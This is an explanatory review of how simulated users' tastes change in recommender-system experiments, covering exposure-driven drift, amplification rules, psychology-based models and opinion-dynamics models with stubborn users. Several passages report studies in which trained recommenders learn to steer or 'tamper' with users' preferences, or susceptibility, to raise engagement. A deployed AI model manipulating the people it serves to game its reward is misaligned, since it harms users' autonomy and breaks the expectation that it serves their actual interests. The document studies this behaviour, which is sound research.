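# How Simulated Users Change Their Preferences: Exposure-Driven and Opinion-Dynamics Models

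## What is a simulated user with changing preferences, and why build one?

A recommender system is software that picks which films, songs, posts or products a person sees next, usually based on what that person and others have chosen before. A simulated user takes the person's place in an experiment. It consists of a few numbers that represent current tastes or opinions and a rule that changes those numbers after each recommendation. Researchers run the recommender and the simulated user together, often for hundreds of rounds, and then examine the resulting tastes.

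Most recommenders are built on the assumption that users' tastes don't change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, give the example of matrix factorization, a standard method that fills in the missing entries in a single table of users' ratings. Using a single table makes sense only if a person would rate a given film the same way next year. If recommendations do change tastes, software trained to maximise viewing might end up changing them because viewers with the new tastes watch more. Researchers usually test whether this would happen by using simulated users, and the result depends a good deal on the rule they write for how those users' tastes change.

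### One round of the simulation

Suppose a streaming service has one viewer, whose taste is measured on a scale from 0 (quiet dramas) to 1 (loud action films). Her taste is at 0.4, and that number is her *user state*. The service's *catalogue* has plenty of films at every tenth of the scale. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next film to show her. Many simulations represent the user with a vector of numbers and show a list of items at a time, but the logic is the same.

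*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source package for such experiments, in which each round has five steps. First, the system predicts how much each user would like each item. It then shows each user a set of items, usually the ones it predicts she will like most, sometimes with a few random ones mixed in. The user consumes one of them based on her actual preferences, which may differ from the predicted ones. The system records the choice and updates its estimates. Finally, a measurement module logs whatever the researcher is tracking, such as the prediction error. In the streaming example, the service might have an estimate of 0.5 for a viewer whose actual preference is 0.4. It shows her a film at 0.5, she watches most of it, and the service logs the minutes.

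T-RECS also lets the researcher change the user's actual preferences in response to what she consumes. If the viewer drifts a tenth of the way toward each film she watches, a film at 0.5 moves her from 0.4 to 0.41, where she starts the next round. Some simulators keep the catalogue fixed, while others let creators add to it. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), only some users are active at any step, and each active user picks from the recommended list with a set probability. The recommender updates its scores only at the end of each epoch, which is a block of steps.

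*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) models the user with two equations. The first, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), gives the user's next state from the current state x, the recommendation u and a noise term w that covers everything else that happens to the user. The second, y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t)), gives the behaviour that the service can observe, such as a click. The recommender has its own pair of equations, and each side's output is the other side's input. The state can represent something other than taste, such as attention span in one of the paper's examples. At each step, the attention span halves and then grows by the quality of the video shown, while watch time equals quality times attention. If every video has quality 1, the attention span settles at 2.

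### The update rule and the reward

The function f is the *update rule*. The modeller also has to choose a reward, the score the policy is trained to raise. This is usually an *engagement reward*, computed from clicks, ratings or watch time. For instance, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses the inner product of the user's preference vector and the item's vector, so a better match gives a higher reward. The update rule and the reward are separate choices, and any finding about manipulation depends on both, as a small invented calculation shows.

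Suppose the reward is minutes watched, calculated as 60 × (1 − distance between viewer and film) × (1 + viewer's position). The viewer's position matters because people at the action end of the axis watch more of everything. If a service shows a viewer at 0.4 a film at 0.4 every evening, she watches for 84 minutes each time and her position doesn't change. If a second service shows her only films at 1.0, she watches for 34 minutes on the first evening, but each film moves her a tenth of the remaining distance toward 1.0. By the eleventh evening she watches for 85 minutes, and by the twenty-fifth the second service's total minutes exceed the first's. In the long run she watches for nearly two hours a night.

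Without the last factor in the reward, a well-matched film earns 60 minutes whatever the viewer's taste. Her taste still drifts as before, but no plan can beat showing her films at 0.4. With the factor restored but her taste fixed, the action films always earn 34 minutes. Changing her taste increases the reward only in the original version, where the modeller included both the factor and the drift.

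### Looking one step ahead, or many

A *myopic* policy maximises only the reward of the next step. In the calculation above, it shows films at 0.4 because no other film earns as much tonight. A *long-horizon* policy maximises total reward over many steps, so it may show films that earn less for several evenings if later evenings more than make up the difference. Engineers usually train such policies by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to more total reward. *Steering* means choosing items because they move the user into a state that earns more later. A policy can learn to steer without anyone programming it to, provided that steering earns the highest total reward and training finds it.

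Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why changing a user's tastes might increase engagement: the catalogue may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones. Their experiment uses a variant of this idea, with tastes represented as directions around a circle. Users start near 130 degrees, and around 80 and 270 degrees they choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. The long-horizon policy collected more engagement than the myopic one, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same chosen items by users' initial tastes, the long-horizon policy scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The myopic policy also moved users in the same direction, though less far. It did not plan this shift, but a policy can change users' tastes even when the change doesn't increase its engagement.

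Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a way to tell the two apart. They compare the trained policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect the user's later preferences. If the policies differ in even one situation, the recommender is exploiting what they call user tampering. The full comparison is possible only in a simulation, where researchers can turn off this influence and retrain the recommender.

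Making a policy myopic may not stop it from changing users, even though such changes can only raise *future* reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained learners that looked only one step ahead, using an outer procedure that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best. In small test problems, the outer procedure often selected learners that gave up present performance for later gains, although none had a long-horizon objective. In a simulated news service, the same procedure made users' interests change faster and further.

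### Changed, learned, or merely clicked

In the earlier example, the service's estimate is 0.5 when the viewer is at 0.4. The estimate can become accurate if the service lowers it or if the viewer moves up. If the service keeps its estimate and shows her films at 0.5 for twenty evenings, the drift rule moves her to 0.49, and the estimate is nearly correct. The prediction error shrinks in both cases, and the service's records would show an improvement. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds a third possibility, that the system has taught people to behave in ways that raise its score, and notes that the three are hard to tell apart from outside. In a simulation, the researcher can look at the user state directly. Dean and colleagues' survey accordingly excludes models in which only the system's estimate changes, even though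 those models also contain a feedback loop.

Clicks are weak evidence of taste because people can click on the same item for different reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but an article on federal politics will suit Alice much better. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a *revealed* preference, and one that the person reports when asked a *stated* preference. Simulations connect hidden tastes to choices with a choice model, a formula that turns a user's taste into a probability of choosing each item. A common one, which Carroll and colleagues use, makes the probability grow exponentially with the match between item and taste, so the viewer at 0.4 mostly picks films near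 her taste but occasionally picks something else.

Preferences also differ from beliefs, since a viewer can be wrong about a film's length in a way that they cannot be wrong to like short films. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the mathematical study of opinion change, defines an opinion as a subjective view and treats attitudes, ideologies and preferences as related concepts from neighbouring disciplines, each with its own theories. Modellers of recommenders often distinguish these terms less carefully. Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, state that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Treating them as interchangeable is convenient because most of the available update rules began as rules about opinions or beliefs.

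### Why not study real people?

Carroll and colleagues sort existing work into three kinds: analysis of old records, simulation with hand-written users, and direct intervention on real ones. Old records show how people behaved under the recommender that was running at the time, but not how they would have reacted to a different one. Intervention can show this, but the users' preferences still can't be observed directly, so there is nothing to check an estimate of them against. Intervention may also harm users, because testing whether a policy manipulates people requires exposing them to it. Carroll and colleagues mention cost and the risk of side effects as reasons to keep unsafe policies away from live users during training. Lucherini and colleagues add that phenomena such as the filter bubble, in which a person sees an ever narrower range of material, build up over many interactions, so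 a study of a single moment will miss them.

The drawback is that the results depend on assumptions about the user. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) defines simulations as experiments that resemble real situations "based on assumptions about user behavior". *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a book-length survey, lists the main toolkits for studying recommenders over long periods and judges their user models overly simplistic. In an example from one of those toolkits, *RecSim NG* (2021), the user's interests move toward or away from the consumed item in proportion to its quality. If the step is one tenth of the distance between viewer and film, a film at 1.0 with quality +1 would move a viewer from 0.4 to 0.46, and one with quality −1 would move her to 0.34. More recently, developers have used language models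 to simulate the user, a trend that *SimRec* (2026) documents for conversational recommenders. Studies of manipulation have mostly kept to written formulas, which readers can at least check line by line.

Simulation studies of manipulation can build the researchers' expectations into their starting assumptions, although Lucherini and colleagues count it as a strength of simulation that researchers need not do this, because results emerge from many small interactions. Krueger and colleagues say that users in their news environment shift "by construction", and that they tested whether the training method speeds up the shift. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may lack that property. Such experiments can establish that a training method will find a way to improve its score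 by changing users when one exists, but whether one exists for real viewers depends on how their preferences change.

### Where the rules come from

The oldest of the rules come from mathematical sociology and were not designed for recommender systems. In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) start with the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 wanted to measure social power. In his model, each member of a group repeatedly adopts the average of the opinions they can see, including their own. If three people stand in a line and each sees only their immediate neighbours, the group ends in agreement, and the middle person's first opinion counts for three sevenths of the result, against two sevenths for each of the others. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general version for a panel of experts, who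 each start with a probability estimate and revise it by weighted averaging until they all share one.

Robert Abelson, working on similar models in the 1960s, found that they led to consensus under almost any assumption he tried, and asked what assumptions would produce the lasting divisions seen in real communities. In 1968 Michael Taylor offered one answer by adding sources, such as mass media, that influence people's opinions while their own positions stay fixed. Mathematically, a film in a catalogue is a source of this kind. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later gave each person a permanent attachment to their initial opinion. Their model has been tested more directly than most classical models, in experiments with small and medium-sized groups.

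Physicists modeled a society as they would a magnet, with yes-or-no opinions in place of the two directions of an atom's spin, and looked for the conditions under which a crowd comes to agree or splits into camps. Starnini and colleagues describe how this work grew from a fringe interest into an active field of physics and adopted ideas from psychology, such as the "boomerang effect" of the 1950s, in which an attempt to persuade someone pushes their opinion further away. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) takes its rules directly from psychology, starting with three effects, one of which is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. Carroll and colleagues borrowed a theory from economics in which people partly choose their own future preferences, leaning toward those that will be easier to satisfy.

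This mixture has produced four families of update rule, which give different results when the viewer at 0.4 is shown an action film at 1.0. In exposure-driven models, she drifts toward whatever she consumes. In the averaging models of DeGroot and of Friedkin and Johnsen, her new position is a weighted average of her old one and the film's. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also keeps pulling her back toward an *innate opinion*, the fixed point she started from. In bounded-confidence models, she responds only to items within a certain distance, the *confidence bound*. With a bound of 0.3, the film at 1.0 would not move her, but one at 0.6 would draw her closer. In geometric models, her taste is a direction in a many-dimensional space, which turns toward items she likes (*assimilation*) and away from items she dislikes (*repulsion*), so disliking the action film might make her fonder of quiet dramas.

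## What happens if users drift toward whatever they consume?

The simplest exposure-driven rule moves the user a fixed fraction of the way toward each item she consumes:

next state = state + γ(item − state)

The fraction γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and in the streaming example it was one tenth. Suppose the viewer at 0.4 watches only films at 1.0. Each film removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after t films 0.9^t of the original distance remains. After 7 films, 48% remains and she is at 0.71. After 22 films, just under 10% remains and she is at 0.94. She keeps getting closer to 1.0 without reaching it, and nothing in the rule moves her back toward 0.4.

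A viewer's starting point soon has little effect on her state. If a second viewer starts at 0 and watches the same films, the gap between the two shrinks by a tenth with every film, whichever films they are, and falls from 0.4 to 0.04 after 22. A viewer's state is a weighted average of her starting point and every film she has watched, with more weight on recent films than on older ones. An average cannot fall outside the range of its inputs, so a viewer who starts at 0.4 and watches only films between 0.3 and 0.7 stays between 0.3 and 0.7. When taste has several dimensions, her state stays within the convex hull of her starting point and the films she has watched, which is the region a rubber band stretched around those points would enclose.

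A recommender can move the user almost anywhere inside that region. Alternating films at 0 and 1 will hold her close to 0.5, even if the catalogue contains nothing in the middle. The most distant film moves her fastest, because the step is proportional to the distance. Moving her from 0.4 past 0.5 takes seven films at 0.6, but only two at 1.0.

All this assumes that the user watches what the service shows her. If only consumption changes her preferences, action films that she skips have no effect, and the service has to find films she will accept in order to influence her. If exposure is enough, the service can change her preferences even with films she never opens. Modellers have made different assumptions about this, often without comment.

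### What moves the user

In T-RECS, the package that Lucherini and colleagues built, a user's taste is a vector, and drift rotates it toward the item she has chosen. If the two vectors are at right angles and hers turns a tenth of the way each time, the first item turns it by 9 degrees, and the remaining angle then shrinks just as the distance did before. Rotation preserves the vector's length, which represents the strength of her taste, whereas straight-line drift can shorten it. Halfway along a straight line between two equally long vectors at right angles, the user's vector has only 71% of its original length. If the two vectors point in opposite directions, the line passes through zero, where she has no preferences.

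Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues (2021), in *Where To Next?*, fitted a drift rule to real records, including 18 quarters of listening by 10,000 Spotify users in the UK. Each user's state is a running average of how their listening divides among 4,430 genres, with the newest quarter given weight γ. Everything the user plays counts, whether or not the service recommended it. For Spotify, the fitted γ was 0.36 per quarter, so old listening keeps about a tenth of its weight after five quarters. It was 0.80 per quarter for users of the music site Last.fm, and between 0.4 and 0.5 per year for film ratings and restaurant reviews.

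These values are for whole periods, so they imply much slower drift per item than the streaming example does. For a listener who plays 500 tracks a quarter, 0.36 per quarter is less than one thousandth per track. The values also don't show that listening changes taste, since a person who takes up jazz because of a new friend would leave the same records. The full model predicted the next quarter's genre shares only a little better than copying the current quarter did, with an error of 0.378 against 0.389 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also contains a table of transitions between genres, so it can forecast a move to a genre the listener has never played. Transition weights can differ greatly by direction, with 0.87 from jamgrass to jam bands and 0.0014 from jam bands to jamgrass.

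*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) makes the direction of the move partly random. The paper tests an algorithm called SlateQ on simulated users who each have an interest between −1 and 1 in every topic, and only consumption changes these interests. When a user consumes something on a topic, an interest of 0.5 rises three times out of four, and an interest of −0.5 falls three times out of four. The steps get smaller toward either extreme. Under the basic rule, a viewer who watches a film she dislikes comes to like such films a little more, but here she will probably like them less. *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020) describes a similar rule in an environment from the open-source simulator RecSim, where a click tends to strengthen an interest that was already high.

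In other simulations of that period, exposure alone can change a user's preferences. In one environment of the simulator that accompanies *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), recommendations can make a user fonder of a topic or bored with it. *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests* (2018) divides topics into those that users like more after repeated showings and those that they like less. The recommender in that model doesn't account for its influence on users.

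### Rules that amplify

Under the basic rule, the user stops drifting once she reaches the item. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied rules under which a user's interest in an item can reinforce itself. Their simulated user has a separate interest score for each item, which can be any number. When the service shows her an item, the probability that she clicks depends on the score: 50% at a score of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. A click raises the score by a fixed step and a skip lowers it by the same step, so every exposure changes the score. At a score of 1, clicks outnumber skips by almost three to one, so the score tends to rise. As it rises, skips become rarer and it tends to rise faster. A score below zero tends to fall in the same way.

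Jiang and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose that each change in the score has a maximum size, that very high scores rise on average and very low ones fall, and that these average changes don't shrink to zero. Then, under mild further conditions, the score will eventually move toward plus or minus infinity as long as the service keeps showing the item, and the choice of recommender affects only how fast this happens.

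The simulation compared five recommenders over 5,000 rounds, each showing the user five of 100 items at a time. Her interests changed fastest when the recommender chose items using advance information about how strongly each would shift them. The second fastest change came from a recommender with exact data on her current interests, followed by two standard algorithms that had to learn her interests by trial. Random recommendations changed her interests most slowly. With every recommender except the random one, her top interests quickly narrowed to five items. Adding small random errors to the recommender with exact data on her interests sped up the change, because the errors uncovered items whose scores could rise faster than those of its usual picks.

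Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items steadily, so that no item has to recur forever. In their simulations, this worked for the random recommender and both learning algorithms, although one of them worked only if the catalogue grew in proportion to time. It failed for the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, which kept recommending the same favourites.

They also analyse a linear rule, in which the next interest equals (1 + k) times the present one plus a constant b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially from almost any starting point. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. The basic drift rule is this rule with k = −γ and b = γ × item, so interest settles at the item. The same equation can therefore produce either drift or amplification, and the modeller's choice of sign for k decides whether the simulated user goes to an extreme.

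Items in Jiang and colleagues' model are independent, so growing fonder of one war film doesn't change how a viewer feels about another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) links items through shared features, as matrix factorization does. The service uses its estimate of the user to score each item, then converts the score into a predicted probability that she will like it. Her true probability is always somewhat more extreme than the prediction. At a score of 1 and a middling sensitivity of 0.5, the service predicts 73%, but she likes the item 85% of the time. The service raises its estimate because she likes the item more often than predicted, and her true probability then rises above the new prediction. At a score of 2 the gap is only half a percentage point, so the growth slows but does not stop.

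Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the estimated user vector gets longer in every round, provided that it doesn't start at zero and that the items vary along every feature dimension. The length could still approach a limit, because the increases could get smaller and smaller. In their simulations, the length kept growing, and users became nearly certain to like some items and dislike the rest. When simulated users initially leaned toward a problematic type of content, the recommender showed them more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue.

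This user's liking for every item, shown or not, is a function of the service's estimate, so neither exposure nor consumption changes her preferences directly. If an engineer reset that estimate to zero, she would immediately be as likely to dislike any item as to like it. The same assumption favors one of the proposed remedies. Kalimeris and colleagues found that a service that updates its estimates more slowly changes the user more slowly, but the assumption nearly guarantees this result.

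They also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each group. For people whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, the treatment cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. These people saw fewer of the videos and interacted with content up to 2% more. This is good evidence that Facebook could demote the videos without losing engagement, but it does not test the amplification rule, because cutting the scores reduces exposure whether or not anyone's taste has changed.

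### Three effects from psychology

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues argue that an update rule should start from an effect that psychologists have documented. The modeller then writes the effect as a formula, simulates it with several recommenders to get predictions, and compares these with data from a real service. They did this for three effects, but without the comparison to real data. In their models, users and items are vectors, and a user's rating of an item is the inner product of the two plus noise.

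- **Mere exposure**, the growth of liking with familiarity, follows the basic drift rule.
- **Operant conditioning** is the tendency to repeat what has been rewarding and avoid what has been unpleasant. If an item pleases the user more than recent items have led her to expect, she moves toward it. If it disappoints her, she moves toward its exact opposite. The step is γ times the size of the surprise times the distance to that target.
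- **Hedonic adaptation** is the return to a usual level of enjoyment after a change. The user moves a fraction γ of the way back to a permanent baseline, whatever the service recommends, which resembles the pull of an innate opinion.

The rules treat exposure and consumption as the same, a simplification that Curmei and colleagues acknowledge. They also keep tastes bounded, because each step moves the user part of the way toward an item, an item's opposite or her baseline, so she never leaves the convex hull of these points and her starting position.

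The main simulations use 1,000 items scattered around the origin of a two-dimensional space, with γ = 0.1 for mere exposure. A uniform policy, which picks items at random, keeps the mere-exposure user near the origin, where she has no strong tastes. A greedy policy always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, so she drifts toward that item, rates it higher still, and ends up beside it. A softmax policy picks items at random but favours those with high predicted ratings, to a degree set by a parameter β. Under this policy she keeps moving around the space of items. She moves more slowly with β = 3 than with β = 1, but stays farther from the origin and holds stronger tastes.

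The same greedy policy sends the operant-conditioning user through cycles. An item pleases her, she moves toward it, and the next showing pleases her more. Eventually her expectations catch up, and a small random disappointment turns her toward the item's opposite. Because the opposite is so far away, even a slight disappointment removes much of her interest. Her ratings then fall below her expectations, so the next showing disappoints her more. She ends up bored with everything until her expectations drop far enough for something to please her again. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and say this makes it particularly important to test the rule on real data. Hedonic adaptation alone takes the user to her baseline under any policy. When the researchers combined a weak version of it with either of the other effects, she still wandered or cycled, but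 closer to the baseline.

Curmei and colleagues next designed a recommender to exploit this wandering. They prove that, for a user with fixed tastes, a softmax policy gives the best possible trade-off between average rating and variety of consumption. Their "momentum" recommender is a softmax policy restricted to items that lie in the direction in which its estimate of the user has just moved. The restriction does harm when tastes are fixed, but under mere exposure it moves the user around the space faster, and she consumes more varied items and rates them higher than under ordinary softmax. The policy was designed to move users rather than trained to do so, but a company that compared the two policies on engagement and diversity, two common measures, would choose it over ordinary softmax. Curmei and colleagues call this way of increasing diversity arguably undesirable.

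They criticise several earlier models. They say Carroll and colleagues borrowed an economic theory without discussing whether it applies to recommender systems. They object to Kalimeris and colleagues' rule because the service's estimate acts directly on the user's taste, which may get the causal relationship wrong. They also argue that Jiang and colleagues' prediction of unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible.

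This last objection is weaker than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems also hold on a bounded scale, where scores approach the end of the scale instead of infinity. A score that grows without limit then means only that the user becomes almost certain to click. Curmei and colleagues would probably find that implausible too, since they doubt any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. But their own mere-exposure user does this under a greedy policy, because the policy offers her nothing else. The same is largely true of the users in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

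### What simulations assume now

In recent work, Lankireddy and colleagues also assume that users' preferences move toward what is recommended. Their recommender is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from feedback after every recommendation and treats tastes as fixed. Under certain conditions, it still learns what the population prefers, even though its recommendations keep changing those preferences. Algorithms that rely more on past feedback and try fewer new items can polarise users.

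Other work relies less on a formula for taste. *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning* (Marey, Laclau and colleagues, 2025) uses streaming data to learn patterns of changing taste. In the simulator from *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), software agents read a page of recommended titles and descriptions as text, and can click to see a longer description.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), users choose from the recommended list with a set probability. Otherwise they choose from a personal list of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% items that are new to them. Users have no drifting taste vector, but their past consumption still affects later choices because it determines which old favourites enter their personal list and because the service retrains on it. The simulations start from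 real data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening.

In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, when the probability of following recommendations was held fixed, the variety of items individual users consumed fell over time with every recommender and in both datasets. Users who followed recommendations more often could still appear to consume a wider variety when compared at the end of the simulation. Habit and retraining were enough to narrow consumption, without any rule that moved users' tastes toward what they consumed. A service therefore cannot conclude that its users' tastes have drifted just because their choices have narrowed.

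## How far can a recommender move a user who holds on to an original opinion?

Under the drift rule, nothing pulls a viewer back toward her old taste, so a recommender can take her as far as its catalogue reaches. DeGroot's model of a group of people has the same property. In it, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions in the group:

next opinion of person i = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

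Here x₁ to xₙ are the current opinions of the n members, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. People usually give themselves some weight.

### A neighbour who never updates

This model can represent a recommender as a group member that gives no weight to anyone else's opinion, and whose own "opinion" at each step is the position of the item it shows. Suppose the viewer in the streaming example has no other contacts and gives a weight of 0.1 to the film and 0.9 to herself. Her next state is then 0.9 × state + 0.1 × item, which is the drift rule with γ = 0.1.

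Suppose she has a brother who never opens the service but gives her opinion a weight of 0.1 and his own 0.9. Both start at 0.4. After she has watched 22 films at 1.0, she is at 0.94 and he is at 0.80. After 40 films, he is at 0.95. His opinion lags behind hers but approaches the same value.

If no user holds on to an original opinion, a recommender that always shows the same item brings everyone's opinion to that item's position in any network where its influence reaches everyone, directly or through other people. This follows from a convergence theorem that Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) use in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*. The theorem applies when every member of a group is either stubborn, meaning they give some permanent weight to their initial opinion, or influenced by someone stubborn, directly or through others. Such a group has exactly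 one resting point, a set of opinions that no longer changes, and always settles there. Here the recommender is the only stubborn member. Full agreement with its item is a resting point because averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so the group must settle there regardless of the users' starting opinions.

### An opinion that pulls back

Friedkin and Johnsen's model gives users an innate opinion that never loses its weight. For a single user and a recommender, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, write it as

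next = α × innate + β × present + (1 − α − β) × item

With α = 0 this is the drift rule again. To find where the user stops under a constant item, set the next opinion equal to the present one and solve:

resting point = [α × innate + (1 − α − β) × item] / (1 − β)

If α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the item has a weight of 0.2. The resting point is 0.6 × innate + 0.4 × item, so the user's opinion settles 40% of the way from her innate opinion to the item. If her innate opinion is 0.4, films at 1.0 move her to 0.52, then 0.58, 0.61 and 0.625, but never past 0.64. Each film halves the remaining distance to 0.64 because β is 0.5.

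Her resting point depends only on the ratio of the innate opinion's weight to the item's, which is three to two here. The weight on her present opinion determines how quickly she approaches it. With weights of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, she would have the same resting point but need about 14 films to get halfway there. Her first film moves her exactly as far as it would under the drift rule with γ equal to the item's weight, because she starts at her innate opinion and it doesn't yet hold her back. The ceiling affects her movement only from the second film onward, so an experiment with a single exposure can't detect it.

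When the service stops showing her action films, her opinion moves back toward its innate value of 0.4. If the service switches to films that match her present taste exactly, her next opinion is 0.3 × innate + 0.7 × present, so each film removes 30% of her remaining distance from 0.4. Seven films bring her from 0.64 down to 0.42. The service can hold her at 0.64 only by showing her films at 1.0 indefinitely, and those films will always be 0.36 away from what she likes.

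This can make steering counterproductive. With the watch-time formula from the earlier example, a viewer who simply drifted eventually watched for nearly two hours a night when shown only films at 1.0. If she has an innate opinion with α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, she never watches those films for more than 63 minutes a night, whereas she watches films at 0.4 for 84 minutes. No other constant choice of film beats 84 minutes in the long run. But if α is only 0.1, showing her films at 1.0 moves her to 0.88 and she watches for 99 minutes. With the same reward, whether steering increases her watch time therefore depends on the modeller's choice of α.

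### People who never see the item

In a network, each user has a *susceptibility*, which is the total weight she gives to everything except her innate opinion:

next = susceptibility × (weighted average of the opinions she encounters, including her own) + (1 − susceptibility) × innate

The viewer with α = 0.3 has a susceptibility of 0.7. Many papers use the complementary number, 0.3, and call it stubbornness or resistance.

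Suppose her brother, who still never opens the service, also has an innate opinion of 0.4. He gives it a weight of 0.3, his present opinion 0.5, and his sister's opinion 0.2. She settles at 0.64, and he settles 40% of the way from 0.4 to 0.64, at just under 0.50. A friend who has the same innate opinion and weights, but hears only from the brother, moves to 0.44. Each person after the sister shifts only 40% as far as the person before, whereas in DeGroot's model everyone along such a chain would eventually reach 1.0.

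Sprenger and colleagues derive a range for every user in a network of this kind. The lower end is where her opinion would settle if the recommender always showed items at 0, and the upper end is where it would settle if the items were always at 1. For the viewer alone, the range is 0.24 to 0.64. They suggest using these ranges to judge how open a network is to manipulation, and perhaps redesigning its connections to narrow the ranges.

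The ranges also depend on how susceptible each person is. In *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) considered someone who changes people's susceptibility but not their innate opinions. Suppose two flatmates have innate opinions of 0 and 1 and listen only to each other. If both have a susceptibility of 0.5, they settle at 0.33 and 0.67. If the first flatmate's susceptibility rises to 0.9, they settle at 0.82 and 0.91. The average opinion rises from 0.50 to 0.86, although nobody has shown either flatmate anything new.

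Abebe and colleagues looked for the susceptibilities that would maximize or minimize the sum of everyone's final opinions. According to the review *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019), they showed that this problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the network, provided that everyone's susceptibility can be changed. The review also reports that a follow-up study disputed one of their findings. A recommender could apply this approach only if it can change users' susceptibility. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search* (2020) cites psychological research in which persuasive technologies adapted to the individual changed people's susceptibility. A platform with that ability could steer users further without changing their innate opinions.

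### Two kinds of article, or many

Several studies have connected users of this kind to a recommender that learns from their behaviour. The earliest, *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019), simulates one reader of a news service. Her opinion lies between −1 and 1, and the service has only two kinds of article, at −1 and at +1. The recommender is rewarded for clicks. The probability of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × article, so a reader at 0.6 clicks on 80% of the articles at +1 and 20% of those at −1. Every article moves her opinion whether or not she clicks, because the model assumes that seeing the headline is enough to influence her.

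The service shows whichever kind of article has had the higher click rate so far, except in 5% of rounds, when it shows the other kind. It does not plan ahead. In one set of simulations, the reader's innate opinion was 0.3, and the weights were 0.15 for the innate opinion, 0.7 for the present one and 0.15 for the article. Articles chosen at random would leave her at 0.15 on average. Under the click-following policy, one kind of article soon dominated. The formula for her long-run opinion gives 0.6 if that kind was +1 and −0.3 if it was −1, which is on the opposite side of the issue from where she started. Chance in the early rounds can decide which outcome the same reader reaches. She clicks on about 77% of articles in the first case and 64% in the second, compared with 50% when articles are random.

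Giving more weight to the innate opinion keeps some readers from ending up on the opposite side of neutral from that opinion. With weights of 0.2 for the innate opinion and 0.1 for the article, only readers whose innate opinion is within 0.45 of neutral can end up on either side.

The service can reduce its effect on readers by choosing more articles at random, but this also reduces clicks. Rossi and colleagues measure the distortion as the difference between the reader's long-run opinion under the policy and under random articles. For a reader whose innate opinion is neutral, the gain in clicks is proportional to the square of the distortion, so halving the distortion removes three quarters of the gain.

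These results depend heavily on the catalogue and the click formula. The catalogue has no neutral articles. Under the formula, a neutral reader clicks half the time whatever the service shows her, while a reader at either extreme can click every time, which makes extreme readers more valuable to the service.

Lanzetti and colleagues kept the single-user equation but let the service show items at any position. The service's reward can be any function that increases as the item gets closer to the user's opinion. The service starts with a random item and repeats whichever item has brought the most reward so far, except that it tries a new random item at regular intervals. The model has many users, who don't influence each other.

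If the service never tries a second item, each user goes to the resting point for the first item she gets. Suppose the items have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' initial opinions, with a standard deviation of 1, and α is close to zero. Each user then ends up at a randomly assigned opinion, typically about 1.4 from where she started. Yet the distribution of opinions across the population stays the same, so a survey comparing it before and after would show no change. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the formulas give a typical shift of 0.57, and the spread of opinions shrinks by 28%, which a survey might well detect. In simulations, Lanzetti and colleagues likewise found that the mismatch between individual and population-wide change was greatest when the innate opinion had little weight, and shrank as that weight increased.

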